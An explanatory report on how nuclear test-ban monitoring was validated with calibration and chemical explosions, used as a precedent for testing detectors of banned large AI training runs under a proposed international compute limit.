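# Nuclear test-ban verification as a precedent for validating AI training-run detection

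## Why a detector of banned acts is hard to test

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, military or civilian, in every environment. A worldwide network of sensors records signals that could indicate a violation. Researchers have more recently proposed a similar ban for artificial intelligence (AI), with an international limit on the size of the computations used to train AI models and monitors to check compliance. No such limit exists. If governments agreed on one, the monitors would be hard to test, a problem that nuclear specialists have been working around for three decades.

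The usual way to test a detector is to stage the event it is meant to detect, repeatedly, and count how often the alarm goes off. Fire engineers light test fires, and airport security managers send colleagues through the scanners with dummy weapons. A ban on the event itself rules this out. The CTBT bans nuclear explosions and makes no exception for testing the monitors, so governments' confidence in the network must rest on other evidence, such as permitted types of explosion or recordings from before the ban. The quality of that evidence matters because a government that distrusts the monitors has less reason to give up its own tests, while one that trusts them too much may miss another country's.

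### The treaty and its monitoring network

The CTBT opened for signature on 24 September 1996 and is still not in force. It becomes binding only when all 44 states on a fixed list have ratified it, and nine have not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Support elsewhere is close to universal. Tonga's ratification on 7 July 2026 brought the count to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, according to the CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation that runs the monitoring network.

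The test ban sets no lower limit on explosive yield. The five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty all take it to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), an anniversary speech by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group. For now, the ban rests more on restraint than on law, and that restraint looks weaker than it did. The United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, according to Lederer's Associated Press report *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

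The network, called the International Monitoring System (IMS), has been running provisionally. The CTBTO has certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities, which use four technologies. Seismic stations record waves that travel through the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Only their evidence can show directly that an explosion was nuclear, because the other three technologies detect a sudden release of energy, whatever caused it.

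The treaty also provides for on-site inspection, in which an international team searches a suspect area, but only after the treaty enters into force. Until then, verification has to rely on remote sensors alone.

### What a monitor has to get right

The IMS has at least five jobs, so there is no single answer to whether it "works". It must detect a signal against constant background noise, locate the source, and identify the event. For a seismic signal, identification mostly means telling an explosion from an earthquake and, harder, a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. Analysts then want an estimate of the event's size, which for a nuclear test is the yield in tons or kilotons of TNT equivalent. Finally, somebody has to attribute the event to a state, which may be easy if it happened under that state's own test site and very hard if it happened under the open ocean.

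Doing one of these jobs well is little evidence of being able to do the next, as a dispute in 2026 illustrates. In February of that year, the US government accused China of conducting a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, put the magnitude at 2.75. According to a briefing paper from VCDNP (2026), a non-proliferation research centre in Vienna, Yeaw said that a seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded the event and that its source lay in the Lop Nur testing grounds. He also said the shape of the signal suggested a single explosion and did not fit mining or an earthquake. China denies having tested.

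The CTBTO's own data are not enough to establish what happened. According to its February statement (CTBTO (2026)), the IMS detected and located two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart. But the network can currently identify events consistent with a nuclear test only from about 500 tonnes of TNT upwards. Both events were far below that, and the organisation declined to assess their cause with confidence from these data alone. Nobody outside China has independent knowledge of what happened, or "ground truth". Without it, we cannot tell whether one station's record was enough to identify a tiny explosion, as the American reading implies, or led to a false accusation, so the case cannot serve as a test of anyone's methods.

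A monitor can fail in two ways. It can miss a violation, either by overlooking it or by classifying it as harmless, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting a harmless event as a violation. The two trade off against each other because analysts have to set a threshold for separating explosions from other events, and a stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses. A detection rate is therefore nearly useless without the false-alarm rate, since a monitor that raised the alarm at every tremor would catch every test that shook the ground.

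### The American goal of 1994

While the test-ban treaty was still being negotiated, the US government wanted a monitoring system that could "detect, locate, identify, and attribute with high confidence" evasively conducted nuclear explosions of a few kilotons in regions of high interest. Lawrence Turnbull of the State Department described this practical goal in the U.S. Department of Energy's *The Non-Proliferation Experiment* (1994), a collection of short papers about a large chemical explosion in Nevada that served as a stand-in for a nuclear one. The ideal was to detect a nuclear explosion of any yield in any environment, but Turnbull acknowledged that no existing or near-future sensor could do that.

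A test is "evasively conducted" when the tester has taken steps to weaken or disguise its signal, which makes it much harder to detect. An unconcealed underground explosion of a few kilotons produces a conspicuous seismic event. Turnbull puts the evasive version at a body-wave magnitude of about 2.5 to 3.0 (body waves are seismic waves that pass through the Earth's interior, and each whole step on the scale is a tenfold change in their amplitude). The disputed 2020 event, at 2.75, is in the middle of that range.

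At that size, earthquakes and man-made explosions are both very numerous. William Leith of the US Geological Survey warns in the same collection that mining blasts may account for a significant fraction of recorded events at low magnitudes, and in some countries for most of them. Turnbull proposed a sequence of statistical judgements to deal with this. Analysts first estimate the probability that an event was an explosion and not an earthquake. If it was probably an explosion, they estimate whether it was one shot or a series, since a series suggests a chemical source. Events that remain after both steps are compared with data from other sensors and possibly verified on the ground. In his account, "high confidence" requires minimizing the number of wrongly identified events.

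A test-ban monitor needs a very low error rate because ordinary explosions are so common. Paul Richards, a seismologist then working with the US arms control agency, reports in the collection that American industry sets off about 30 explosions of more than 50 tons each on a typical working day. That is roughly 7,500 blasts in a year of 250 working days. If a monitor classified 99 per cent of them correctly, it would still raise 75 false alarms a year, from one country and one type of event. If somebody also carried out one real test that year and the monitor caught it, only one of the 76 alarms would be genuine.

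The example is an illustration, and it overstates the practical burden for a reason Richards gives. Nearly all of these blasts are shallow and "ripple-fired", meaning that miners set off many charges in quick succession to break rock or shift soil. Little of the energy travels far as seismic waves, so most of these blasts give weak signals at distant stations, and routine methods already screen out most chemical explosions by these features. Specialists worry more about the exceptions, which include a few industrial shots of over a kiloton each year. W. J. Hannon of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warns that analysts could mistake a large conventional explosion for a nuclear test, or that somebody could use one to hide a nuclear test.

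### Why the missed events are the harder half

One advantage of having so many blasts is that researchers can measure the false-alarm rate. They can collect recordings of thousands of events that they know from mine records to be harmless, run the classifier, and count its mistakes. With 7,500 blasts a year and a true error rate of 1 per cent, they would expect 75 false alarms, and chance alone would move that count by only about nine in either direction.

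Measuring how often a monitor misses nuclear tests requires real tests, and there have been few. If a monitor misses each test independently with probability *p*, the chance that it catches all of *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest *p* for which a perfect record would still occur at least 5 per cent of the time, which is the usual upper bound at 95 per cent confidence. The International Monitoring System (IMS) registered all six tests that North Korea carried out between 2006 and 2017. For *n* = 6 the bound is about 0.39, so this perfect record is compatible with a system that misses more than a third of tests. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent would take about 300 tests without a miss.

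This calculation is too pessimistic about the IMS. Seismologists know how the strength of a signal depends on yield, rock and distance, so they don't have to rely only on a count of detected tests. But the six tests were an easy sample, because North Korea announced them and made no serious attempt to hide them. The American goal of 1994 concerned tests that somebody is trying to hide. Counting the six detections cannot show that the network would catch those, so the case for it has to rest on physics and on the quality of the substitutes physicists can find for a banned test.

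### A ban on large AI training runs

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A training run is the computation that sets or improves these parameters by working through data or practice tasks and repeatedly adjusting them to get better results. Inference is the use of an existing model, for instance to answer customers, without changing its parameters. Specialists measure the size of a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or multiplication.

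*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published proposal for a ban, with a full draft treaty and commentary. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the development of AI much more capable than humans, and acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. The draft would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it in advance and could start only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the premises. Runs below 10²² FLOP would be unrestricted. Additional training of models that predate the agreement, which the draft counts as "post-training", would have a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP.

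Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above the ceiling, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

A monitor for this ban would have much the same jobs as the IMS. It would have to find the chips, work out what they are doing, estimate how much computation they have done, and establish who is responsible. Estimating size matters more for the AI ban, though. The CTBT bans nuclear explosions of every size, so an analyst who is sure that an explosion was nuclear has found a violation, whatever the yield. The draft AI agreement would allow a training run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP with approval but prohibit one of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the monitor would have to estimate a run's size to tell whether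 it broke the rules. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, is more similar in this respect because it capped American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons.

The FLOP count is also a proxy for dangerous capabilities. Proponents of a FLOP limit would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, while computation can be counted. A monitor could therefore detect every training run above the FLOP limit and still miss a dangerous model that took little computation to train. Testing the detector would not reveal this problem, because the fault would be in the rule.

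Identification is again the problem. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification, so a state that suspects a data centre of illegal training cannot rely on the owner's word that the chips do only inference. Illegal training could be hidden among inference and permitted training, much as a nuclear test could be hidden among the earthquakes and quarry blasts that the IMS detects. Inspectors might re-run samples of declared work, or infer the type of job from outside measurements such as power draw. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge the second approach likely to be difficult against a well-resourced state that may be trying to deceive inspectors. They think it is more feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly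 labelled examples of real workloads.

Testing a detector requires workloads whose correct labels are known (ground truth), and a moratorium would make labelled examples of violations scarce. Data centres would still produce enormous numbers of lawful workloads, so inspectors could measure how often a detector raises a false alarm. To measure how often it misses a violation, they would need training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP on current chips and with current methods, which the moratorium is meant to prevent. Developers carry out such runs routinely today. Once a ban took effect, the only new ones would be those that violators carried out in secret, and recordings of old ones would slowly go out of date as chips and software changed. The largest runs that inspectors could routinely observe would be those just under the limit.

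Unlike the CTBT, the draft agreement allows exceptions to its ban. Its technical body could authorise activities such as safety evaluations and medical technology, including supervised training runs above the ceiling. Testing a detector is not among the examples, but the clause also covers other activities that the head of the technical body considers safe, and a trial run might qualify. Such an exception would be awkward to justify, because a full-scale training run held to test the inspectors' methods could produce the kind of model the agreement is meant to prevent. The United States and China would also each hold a veto over the technical body's decisions, so either could block a trial hosted by the other.

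## Chemical explosions that calibrate monitoring stations

The CTBT bans only nuclear explosions, so a government may bury a hundred tons of conventional explosive, set it off at a known time and see where the monitoring network places the event. Kazakhstan and Israel both did this between 1997 and 2011, mostly with American money. These calibration shots are mainly relevant to one of the network's tasks, locating explosions, where an error of some kilometres can send inspectors to the wrong mountain.

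### How arrival times give a location

Explosions and earthquakes send out several kinds of seismic wave. P-waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel, are the fastest. Shear waves, which shake it sideways, arrive later, and the gap grows with distance. Analysts can therefore use one station's recording to estimate how far away an event was, even if they don't know when it happened. Jih and Wagner (2000), in *Location Calibration of Kazakhstan Based on DTRA (U.S.)-NNC (RoK) Joint Experiments (1997-1999)*, measured speeds of about 6.0 km/s for P-waves in the crust of eastern Kazakhstan and about 3.5 km/s for a later train of shear waves. At 300 km, the two arrive about 35 seconds apart. Circles drawn around three stations at the estimated distances meet near the event's location.

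In practice, analysts use a program that fits all the arrivals together to find the latitude, longitude, depth and time of origin. Starting from a guess, the program uses a standard Earth model to predict when each wave should reach each station, then subtracts the predicted times from the observed ones to get the residuals. It adjusts the guess to shrink the residuals and repeats until no change reduces them further. *Revising the Seismic Ground Truth Reference Event Identification Criteria* (Gallacher, Garth and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure for the software of the International Seismological Centre, a British institute that compiles a global earthquake bulletin. The remaining residuals help determine an error ellipse, the area of the map that should contain the true position with a stated probability.

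Seismic wave speed varies from place to place as well as with depth, but the standard models account only for depth. Hot or partly molten rock slows waves down, and a thicker crust keeps them longer in the slow upper layers. Rodgers, Myers and colleagues report in *Analysis of the November 1999 Dead Sea Calibration Shots* that P-waves travel along the top of the mantle (the layer under the crust) at about 7.8 km/s around the Dead Sea. Jih and Wagner found speeds of 7.9 to 8.1 km/s in eastern Kazakhstan. Over 500 km, a wave travelling at 7.8 km/s falls 1.6 seconds behind one travelling at 8.0 km/s.

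This mattered less when the United States and the Soviet Union were watching each other only for large explosions. Analysts could rely mainly on stations more than 2,000 km away, because waves that go that far travel mostly through the deep mantle, where rock is more uniform. The waves from a small explosion may be too weak to detect at that range, so analysts have to use stations within about 1,000 km, which the waves reach through the most irregular rock.

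At 8 km/s, an uncorrected error of one second shifts the inferred distance from a station by 8 km. The treaty's protocol, as printed in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and no more than 50 km across in any direction. A circle of that area has a radius of about 18 km, so an error of 2.3 seconds could put the explosion outside it. Precision also helps when the site is inside, because inspectors and time are limited. The inspected country need not admit more than 40 inspectors at a time, except during drilling, and the inspection lasts 60 days unless the treaty's Executive Council extends it.

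In a full network, if stations surround an event and every wave arrives one second late, the program calculates an event time that is one second too late, but the estimated position hardly moves. Larger position errors come from delays that differ by direction, or from having all the stations on one side. Adding more stations on that side does not help much, because their waves cross the same rock and share the same error.

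### From a known explosion to a correction

With an ordinary earthquake, analysts do not know the place or the time independently, so an error in the Earth model gets mixed up with errors in both. A calibration shot separates them. If *t* is the arrival time at a station, *t*₀ the known moment of the explosion and *T* the travel time that the model predicts for the known distance, the travel-time correction for that path is

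*c* = (*t* − *t*₀) − *T*.

A correction *c* of +1 second means that seismic waves travel more slowly through the rock along this path than the model assumes. When another event occurs near the same place, analysts add *c* to the predicted travel time to that station before they locate the event. They need a separate correction for each station because each path crosses different rock.

The correction's accuracy depends on how well the reference event is known, so seismologists grade these events by how precisely they are located. In the grade GT5, for example, GT stands for "ground truth" and the 5 means that the location is accurate to within 5 km at 95 per cent confidence, as Gallacher explains in a conference poster. GT0 events are deliberately placed and timed explosions. The International Seismological Centre's public list contains 12,278 reference events from 1959 to 2020.

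Most earthquakes do not qualify for the list. Under the rules in force since 2009, a GT5 earthquake needs at least one station within 10 km and enough stations around it that removing any one would leave no gap wider than 160 degrees. The stations must also be evenly spread, and the semi-major axis of the final error ellipse may not exceed 5 km.

Explosions at known locations are also useful for checking these rules, because an earthquake's location is itself an estimate. Gallacher and colleagues relocated a set of explosions from seismic data, measured how far each result lay from the true position, and compared the errors with the criteria. They concluded that the rule about even spacing was rejecting well-located events. For example, a 2018 New Zealand earthquake met the criteria with readings from 32 nearby stations, but adding readings from another 114 would have disqualified it, even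 though they would have improved the coverage. They proposed a replacement measure that can only improve as stations are added.

### How much the corrections improved locations

The largest land campaign took place at the former Soviet nuclear test site near Semipalatinsk, in eastern Kazakhstan. In the late 1990s the United States was paying to close tunnels and boreholes there, and the two countries used some of the explosions for calibration. In 1997 they fired three 25-ton charges at depths from 50 to 550 metres to see how depth affects the signal. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Waveform Data Information Product* lists two more shots in 1998, of 100 and 25 tons. The 100-ton explosion, called Omega-1, was the first of three that size in tunnels under Degelen Mountain. Omega-2 followed in September 1999 and Omega-3 in July 2000.

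Jih worked for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that ran the American side, and Wagner worked for one of its contractors. They used the first five shots to build a simple layered model of the region's crust, then used it to re-estimate the locations of the same five shots. The average error was 8.1 km with IASPEI-91, the standard model that the CTBTO's data centre used, and 2.8 km with the new model. Two variants with a thicker crust gave 3.4 and 3.7 km.

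The error ellipses for the uncorrected locations were also too small. With the standard model, the average ellipse covered 148 square kilometres. A circle of that area has a radius of 6.9 km, which is less than the average error. The new model's ellipses were slightly larger, at 168 square kilometres, but the errors now fell well inside them. For a treaty, realistic error ellipses may matter as much as more accurate locations, because inspectors use the stated uncertainty to decide where to stop looking.

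These figures overstate the new model's accuracy because Jih and Wagner tested it on the same explosions they had used to build it. They acknowledged this problem and called for tests on new events. In the meantime, they located Omega-2 using only the four nearby IMS stations, including Makanchi, which later figured in the American accusation against China. They considered the result reasonably accurate.

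The Dead Sea shots of November 1999 allowed a cleaner test. The Geophysical Institute of Israel detonated charges of 500, 2,060 and 5,000 kg at a depth of about 70 metres on 8, 10 and 11 November. Gitterman and Shapira report in *Audio-Visual and Hydroacoustic Observations of the Dead Sea Calibration Experiment* that the team could time the explosions to about 5 milliseconds. Satellite positioning was accurate to within a few metres, but currents could swing the charges around their anchors, so Gitterman and Shapira put the real location accuracy at about 50 metres, though the shots still counted as GT0.

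Rodgers and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory located each of the two larger shots using corrections calculated from the other. The simpler of the two kinds of correction they tried was a fixed delay for each station. The second kind used kriging, a statistical method that fits a smooth surface to scattered measurements and so averages out differences between neighbouring stations.

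| Shot | Error with no correction | Error with a fixed delay per station | Error with a smoothed surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 November, 2,060 kg | 2.19 km | 5.39 km | 0.5 km |
| 11 November, 5,000 kg | 5.39 km | 3.11 km | 2.5 km |

Even with good ground truth at the source, the fixed delays made one location better and the other much worse. The Livermore team blamed picking errors, which are mistakes in judging when a wave first appears on a noisy recording. If an analyst marks the calibration shot half a second late at one station, a fixed delay carries the mistake over to every later event. The smoothed surface limits the harm because it also draws on readings from neighbouring stations.

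Two explosions are a very small sample, and these two were only about 125 metres apart. Their waves therefore took almost identical paths, which is the easiest case for a correction. Testing how well the Dead Sea corrections work for an event 50 or 100 km away would take further reference events.

### Signal strength is harder to calibrate

The same campaigns were less successful at relating an explosion's size to the strength of its signal. For the three Dead Sea shots, Gitterman and Shapira give local magnitudes of 3.1, 3.6 and 3.9, and a body-wave magnitude of 4.1 for the largest. Rodgers and colleagues estimated body-wave magnitudes of 2.95, 3.45 and 3.6 from the trailing waves at a single Israeli station. The two body-wave estimates for the largest shot differ by half a unit, a factor of about three in amplitude, although both teams knew exactly how much explosive was used.

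A charge's surroundings also strongly affect the strength of its seismic signal. Water transmits an explosion's energy efficiently, and the half-ton Dead Sea shot was seismically about as strong as 25-ton shots in an Israeli quarry and at Semipalatinsk. Even within the same tunnel complex, the strength was hard to predict. Omega-2 and Omega-3 each used 100 tons of explosive in tunnel 160 at Degelen. A number of IMS stations around the world recorded Omega-2, but only two recorded Omega-3, according to Kazakhstan's National Nuclear Center (NNC RK, 2022). The data centre in Vienna left Omega-3 out of its reviewed bulletin, which requires detections from at least three stations. A difference in coupling, the share of an explosion's energy that turns into seismic waves, could explain this, as the earlier explosion may have broken up the surrounding rock.

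Omega-3 shows that one successful detection is not enough to conclude that a network can reliably detect and locate explosions of that size. The network detected and located Omega-2, a 100-ton explosion at Degelen, but Omega-3, a charge of the same size in the same tunnel complex ten months later, did not make the bulletin.

Weak signals also limit the range of a correction, because a shot can calibrate only the paths to stations that record it. Pinsky, Shapira and colleagues, in *Detection and Location of the Dead Sea Shots Using Advanced Processing Techniques*, easily detected the shots at stations within 500 km. At GERESS, an IMS array in Germany some 2,400 km away, the signals barely rose above the noise. The Livermore team likewise found that distant IMS stations had not recorded the shots well. The shots mainly improved models of the region around the Dead Sea, which then had to provide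 the corrections for IMS stations indirectly.

Omega-1 did much better. Douglas, Bowers and colleagues (1999) report in *Putting nuclear-test monitoring to the test* that its signals were detected up to 88 degrees away, or nearly 10,000 km along the Earth's surface. They judged the recordings sufficient to identify the event as suspicious, and wrote that it could have led to a demand for an on-site inspection if the treaty had been in force.

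The detection can count as a success or a failure. The network picked up a small underground explosion at a former nuclear test site and gave analysts good reason to look closer, as its designers intended. But the explosion was a legal chemical blast to close a tunnel. If nobody had announced it, inspectors might have gone to Kazakhstan to investigate.

### Calibrating for sound in the air

The infrasound stations of the IMS need a different kind of calibration. Gibbons (2007) studied more than 100 explosions that the Finnish military had set off at one site to destroy old ammunition. The seismic signals were essentially identical from one blast to the next, but the infrasound signals varied in travel time, strength and number of separate arrivals with the state of the atmosphere.

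A seismic correction measured in 1999 should still be good today because rock stays in place. The atmosphere changes, so a single explosion shows only how sound travelled on that particular afternoon. High-altitude winds can bend sound back towards the ground, and at the latitude of Israel they generally blow westward in summer and eastward in winter. Stations that receive a strong signal in August may receive almost nothing in January.

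The Geophysical Institute of Israel therefore ran its infrasound experiments in both summer and winter, at the Sayarim military range in the Negev desert. On 26 August 2009 it set off about 82 tons of explosive, stacked as a pyramid on soft ground. Infrasound stations to the west and north-west recorded the explosion, the farthest about 3,500 km away near Paris. In January 2011, on the CTBTO's initiative, the institute set off two more explosions, of 10 and 102 tons.

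To send as much energy as possible into the air, the designers detonated the 2009 charge from the bottom upwards. Gitterman, in *Sayarim Infrasound Calibration Explosion*, reports that air pressures close to the blast were higher than predicted, while the crater and the seismic magnitude were smaller than expected. The design worked, but it made Sayarim a poor guide to the seismic signals of other explosions of that size.

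The weight of the charge alone does not determine the yield, even for a GT0 event. Researchers estimated the yield of the 2009 explosion at 96 tons of TNT equivalent, more than the weight of explosive used. The 2011 explosion, which used 102 tons of a weaker ammonium nitrate mixture, had an estimated yield of about 77 tons. The Sayarim shots mainly produced recordings from known sources, which researchers could use to test models of how sound travels through the atmosphere. Those models must then correct for the weather on the day of a real event.

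### What the treaty provides for

The treaty's authors expected both problems, the need for calibration and the risk of mistaking a chemical blast for a nuclear one. Article IV commits each state to cooperate on "confidence-building measures" for these two purposes, and Part III of the protocol sets them out:

- A state gives notice, on a voluntary basis, of any chemical explosion of 300 tonnes or more of TNT equivalent that it detonates as a single explosion. If possible it does so beforehand, with the place, time, type and amount of explosive, layout and purpose.
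- It also supplies yearly information, again voluntarily, on its other chemical explosions above 300 tonnes, such as where they happen and how often.
- It may invite CTBTO staff or other states to visit the sites.
- States may work with the CTBTO to carry out calibration explosions, or share details of explosions planned for other reasons.

The United States wanted binding rules, but other governments feared the burden and doubted the benefit, according to the American article-by-article analysis reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Confidence-Building Measures*. The United States reads the first provision as covering charges that go off simultaneously and the second as including ripple-fired mining blasts that add up to 300 tonnes. It also reads the calibration clause as covering smaller explosions. Canada's implementing act would go further than the treaty by legally requiring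 reports of single blasts of 300 tonnes or more, but Department of Justice Canada lists that provision as not in force.

The network can detect explosions well below the 300-tonne threshold for notification. Omega-1 used a third of that amount and still produced recordings that could have prompted a demand for an inspection. Every calibration shot at Semipalatinsk, Sayarim and the Dead Sea was below the threshold. Governments that want to avoid suspicion have good reason to announce smaller blasts too, especially near an old test site, but the protocol does not require it.

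None of the campaigns depended on the treaty being in force. Governments arranged them directly, often by adding instruments to an explosion already wanted for another purpose. On 29 September 1996, five days after the CTBT opened for signature, a 350-ton blast in a mine on Russia's Kola Peninsula was used to calibrate the experimental network that preceded the IMS (Ringdal, 1996, *Study of the calibration explosion on 29 September 1996*). One result of Omega-1, according to the US Geological Survey, was to show that such large calibration shots were feasible. The Dead Sea work involved diplomacy. Gitterman and Shapira thank an American official for diplomatic and financial support in a politically sensitive area, and the Livermore analysis used data from stations in Israel, Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

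Relying on willing hosts leaves gaps. Jih and Wagner thought the treaty required a calibration programme covering all areas of the world. A government that wanted to hide a test would have little reason to help others measure the rock around its test site, and the protocol does not oblige it to. Earthquakes can fill some of the gaps, but only where they occur and have enough stations around them.

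### Why a correct path says little about the source

Chemical explosions work well for calibrating stations because a seismic wave's travel time depends on the rock between source and station, not on whether a nuclear device or ammonium nitrate produced the wave. The explosion only has to start sharply, at a known place and time, and be strong enough to record, so nobody has to show that it otherwise resembles a nuclear test.

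Identification is different because analysts infer what produced a signal from its shape and frequency content, and a calibration shot can differ from a nuclear test in both. Each Dead Sea explosion created a gas bubble that expanded and contracted as it rose, sending out a further pulse each time. Rodgers and colleagues found the resulting pattern of peaks and troughs in recordings from Saudi Arabia, at the frequencies that theory predicted for the two charges. An underground nuclear test has no such bubble, so an analyst who took the Dead Sea recordings as a model of a nuclear explosion would look for the wrong features, even though the same recordings give excellent travel times.

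The tunnel shots at Degelen resembled nuclear tests more closely, since they were underground and in rock that the Soviet Union had used for such tests. But researchers could not use them to determine how much a chemical explosion's signal differs from that of a nuclear explosion of the same energy. That required recordings of both kinds of explosion in nearly the same rock, and the United States had arranged such a comparison in Nevada in 1993.

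## The 1993 Non-Proliferation Experiment

Just after midnight on 22 September 1993, the US Department of Energy set off about 1.29 million kg of blasting agent in a chamber 390 metres under Rainier Mesa at the Nevada Test Site. The explosion released roughly one kiloton of energy, as much as a small nuclear test. The last American nuclear test had taken place at the same site almost exactly a year earlier.

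The organisers wanted to know whether a chemical explosion of this size could hide a nuclear test or be mistaken for one, the two dangers that Hannon warns of. They also hoped that chemical explosions, which are permitted, could stand in for nuclear tests where none has ever taken place. In those regions, which make up most of the world, monitors can learn from local earthquakes but have no nuclear explosions to compare them with. The more closely a chemical explosion resembles a nuclear one, the better it works as a substitute, but the harder it is for analysts to show that a legitimate chemical explosion was not a nuclear test.

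### The charge and the instruments

Miners cut a cylindrical chamber about 15 metres across and 5 metres high at the end of a new branch of N-Tunnel, a complex inside the mesa. Workers filled it with equal parts of ANFO (ammonium nitrate and fuel oil, a common mining explosive) and an emulsion explosive, then sealed the access tunnel with grout and sandbags. Five booster charges along the chamber's axis set off the whole mass almost at once.

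The organisers knew the place and time of the explosion exactly, but its energy was harder to establish. The mixture detonates only in very large diameters, so a laboratory test of a small sample could not have measured it. Clark Souers and Donald Larson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory explain in the Department of Energy's 1994 collection of papers that the figure had to come from computer calculations and from measurements during the explosion. Supporters of the experiment argued that definitive answers required knowing the energy to within 10 per cent. A team from Los Alamos National Laboratory therefore ran cables through the chamber to time the detonation as it spread. Most researchers used a round figure of 1 kiloton, while Kamm and Bos (1995), in *Comparison of Chemical and Nuclear Explosions*, used about 1.1 kilotons.

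At least 15 organisations took part. They placed about 50 gauges underground, more than 60 stations on top of the mesa and some 400 portable stations across the western United States, and over 90 per cent of the systems returned useful data. Foreign governments sent observers, as did the group of scientific experts that advised the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Everyone who collected data agreed to exchange the raw recordings, which went to the Incorporated Research Institutions for Seismology (IRIS), an American research consortium whose archive lists them under *Non Proliferation Experiment*. Open data let other governments check the American conclusions. Several teams also analysed the explosion independently and reached different answers.

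### Why the site mattered

A seismic recording depends on the explosion, on the rock the waves cross and on the ground under the instrument. If *S* stands for the source, *P* for the path and *R* for the receiver's surroundings, the strength of the recorded signal at frequency *f* is approximately

*A*(*f*) = *S*(*f*) × *P*(*f*) × *R*(*f*).

The experimenters wanted *S*, but the other two terms can easily obscure it. On Rainier Mesa, peak accelerations from a single explosion varied by a factor of three to six between stations because of local ground conditions. But if the same station records two explosions in nearly the same place, *P* and *R* are nearly the same for both. Dividing one recording by the other cancels *P* and *R* and leaves the ratio of the two sources.

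Rainier Mesa was one of the few places where a chemical explosion could be compared with nearby nuclear tests. The Defense Nuclear Agency had carried out 20 nuclear tests in N-Tunnel, several of them within 500 metres of the new chamber and of similar energy. The three most useful were Misty Echo in 1988, Mineral Quarry in 1990 and Hunters Trophy in September 1992, all in the same bed of wet tuff, a rock made of compacted volcanic ash. *Stochastic Source Comparisons Between Nuclear and Chemical Explosions Detonated at Rainier Mesa* (Stump, Pearson and Reinke, 1994) uses recordings of Mineral Quarry, Hunters Trophy and the chemical explosion from identical station sites. The nuclear data therefore existed before the chemical explosion took place, and a country that had stopped testing without keeping such records could not have repeated the experiment.

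Hunters Trophy was close to the chemical explosion but not at the same spot, and sources differ on the distance. Stump and colleagues put it at 273 metres, Kamm and Bos put it at about 600, and the published coordinates of the two explosions imply about 550. Between 5 and 10 Hz, the waves near the source were only 200 to 400 metres long, so even a few hundred metres between the explosions gave the waves noticeably different paths. The team dealt with this by averaging up to 30 recordings of each explosion.

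The team had a second way to remove the effects of the path. Some months earlier, before miners dug the chamber, they had fired 300 pounds (136 kg) of the explosive C-4 at its planned centre. This calibration shot tested the recording equipment and showed how the rock altered a very short, simple pulse from exactly that spot. Dividing the recordings of the main explosion by those of the calibration shot removed the path's effects almost completely and left the difference between a 300-pound charge and a one-kiloton charge.

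From 0.36 to 100 Hz, the averaged ratio of the nuclear signal from Hunters Trophy to the chemical signal stayed close to 1, with a mean of 0.96. The two explosions produced signals of about the same strength and with the same mixture of frequencies. Stump and colleagues concluded that recordings near the source contain little information that could distinguish a chemical explosion from a nuclear one.

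### How large the explosion appeared

Seismologists usually estimate the yield of an underground nuclear test from its magnitude, with a relation of the form

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*.

Here *m* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons. Researchers find the constants *a* and *b* by fitting the relation to past explosions of known yield. The slope *b* describes how quickly magnitude grows with yield. The constant *a* takes in everything else that affects the strength of the signal, including the rock around the charge and the coupling. To estimate a yield, analysts solve for *Y*:

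*Y* = 10^((*m* − *a*)/*b*).

With an illustrative slope *b* of 0.75, doubling the yield adds only 0.23 units to the magnitude (0.30 × *b*). Differences between networks can be just as large. The US Geological Survey gave Hunters Trophy a magnitude of 4.4, while a system that used European stations gave it 4.14. With the same slope, this 0.26 gap would correspond to a 2.2-fold difference in yield, although both magnitudes are for the same explosion. Comparing magnitudes from different networks therefore could not reveal that a chemical explosion couples twice as well as a nuclear one. Researchers have to use the same stations and the same type of wave, with constants fitted for both.

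Better coupling raises magnitude in the same way as higher yield. If a chemical explosion of yield *Y* couples twice as efficiently as a nuclear one, its magnitude is *a* + *b* log₁₀ (2*Y*), the same as that of a nuclear explosion with twice the yield. The teams therefore reported a "nuclear-equivalent yield", the yield of a nuclear test that would have produced the same signal at that place.

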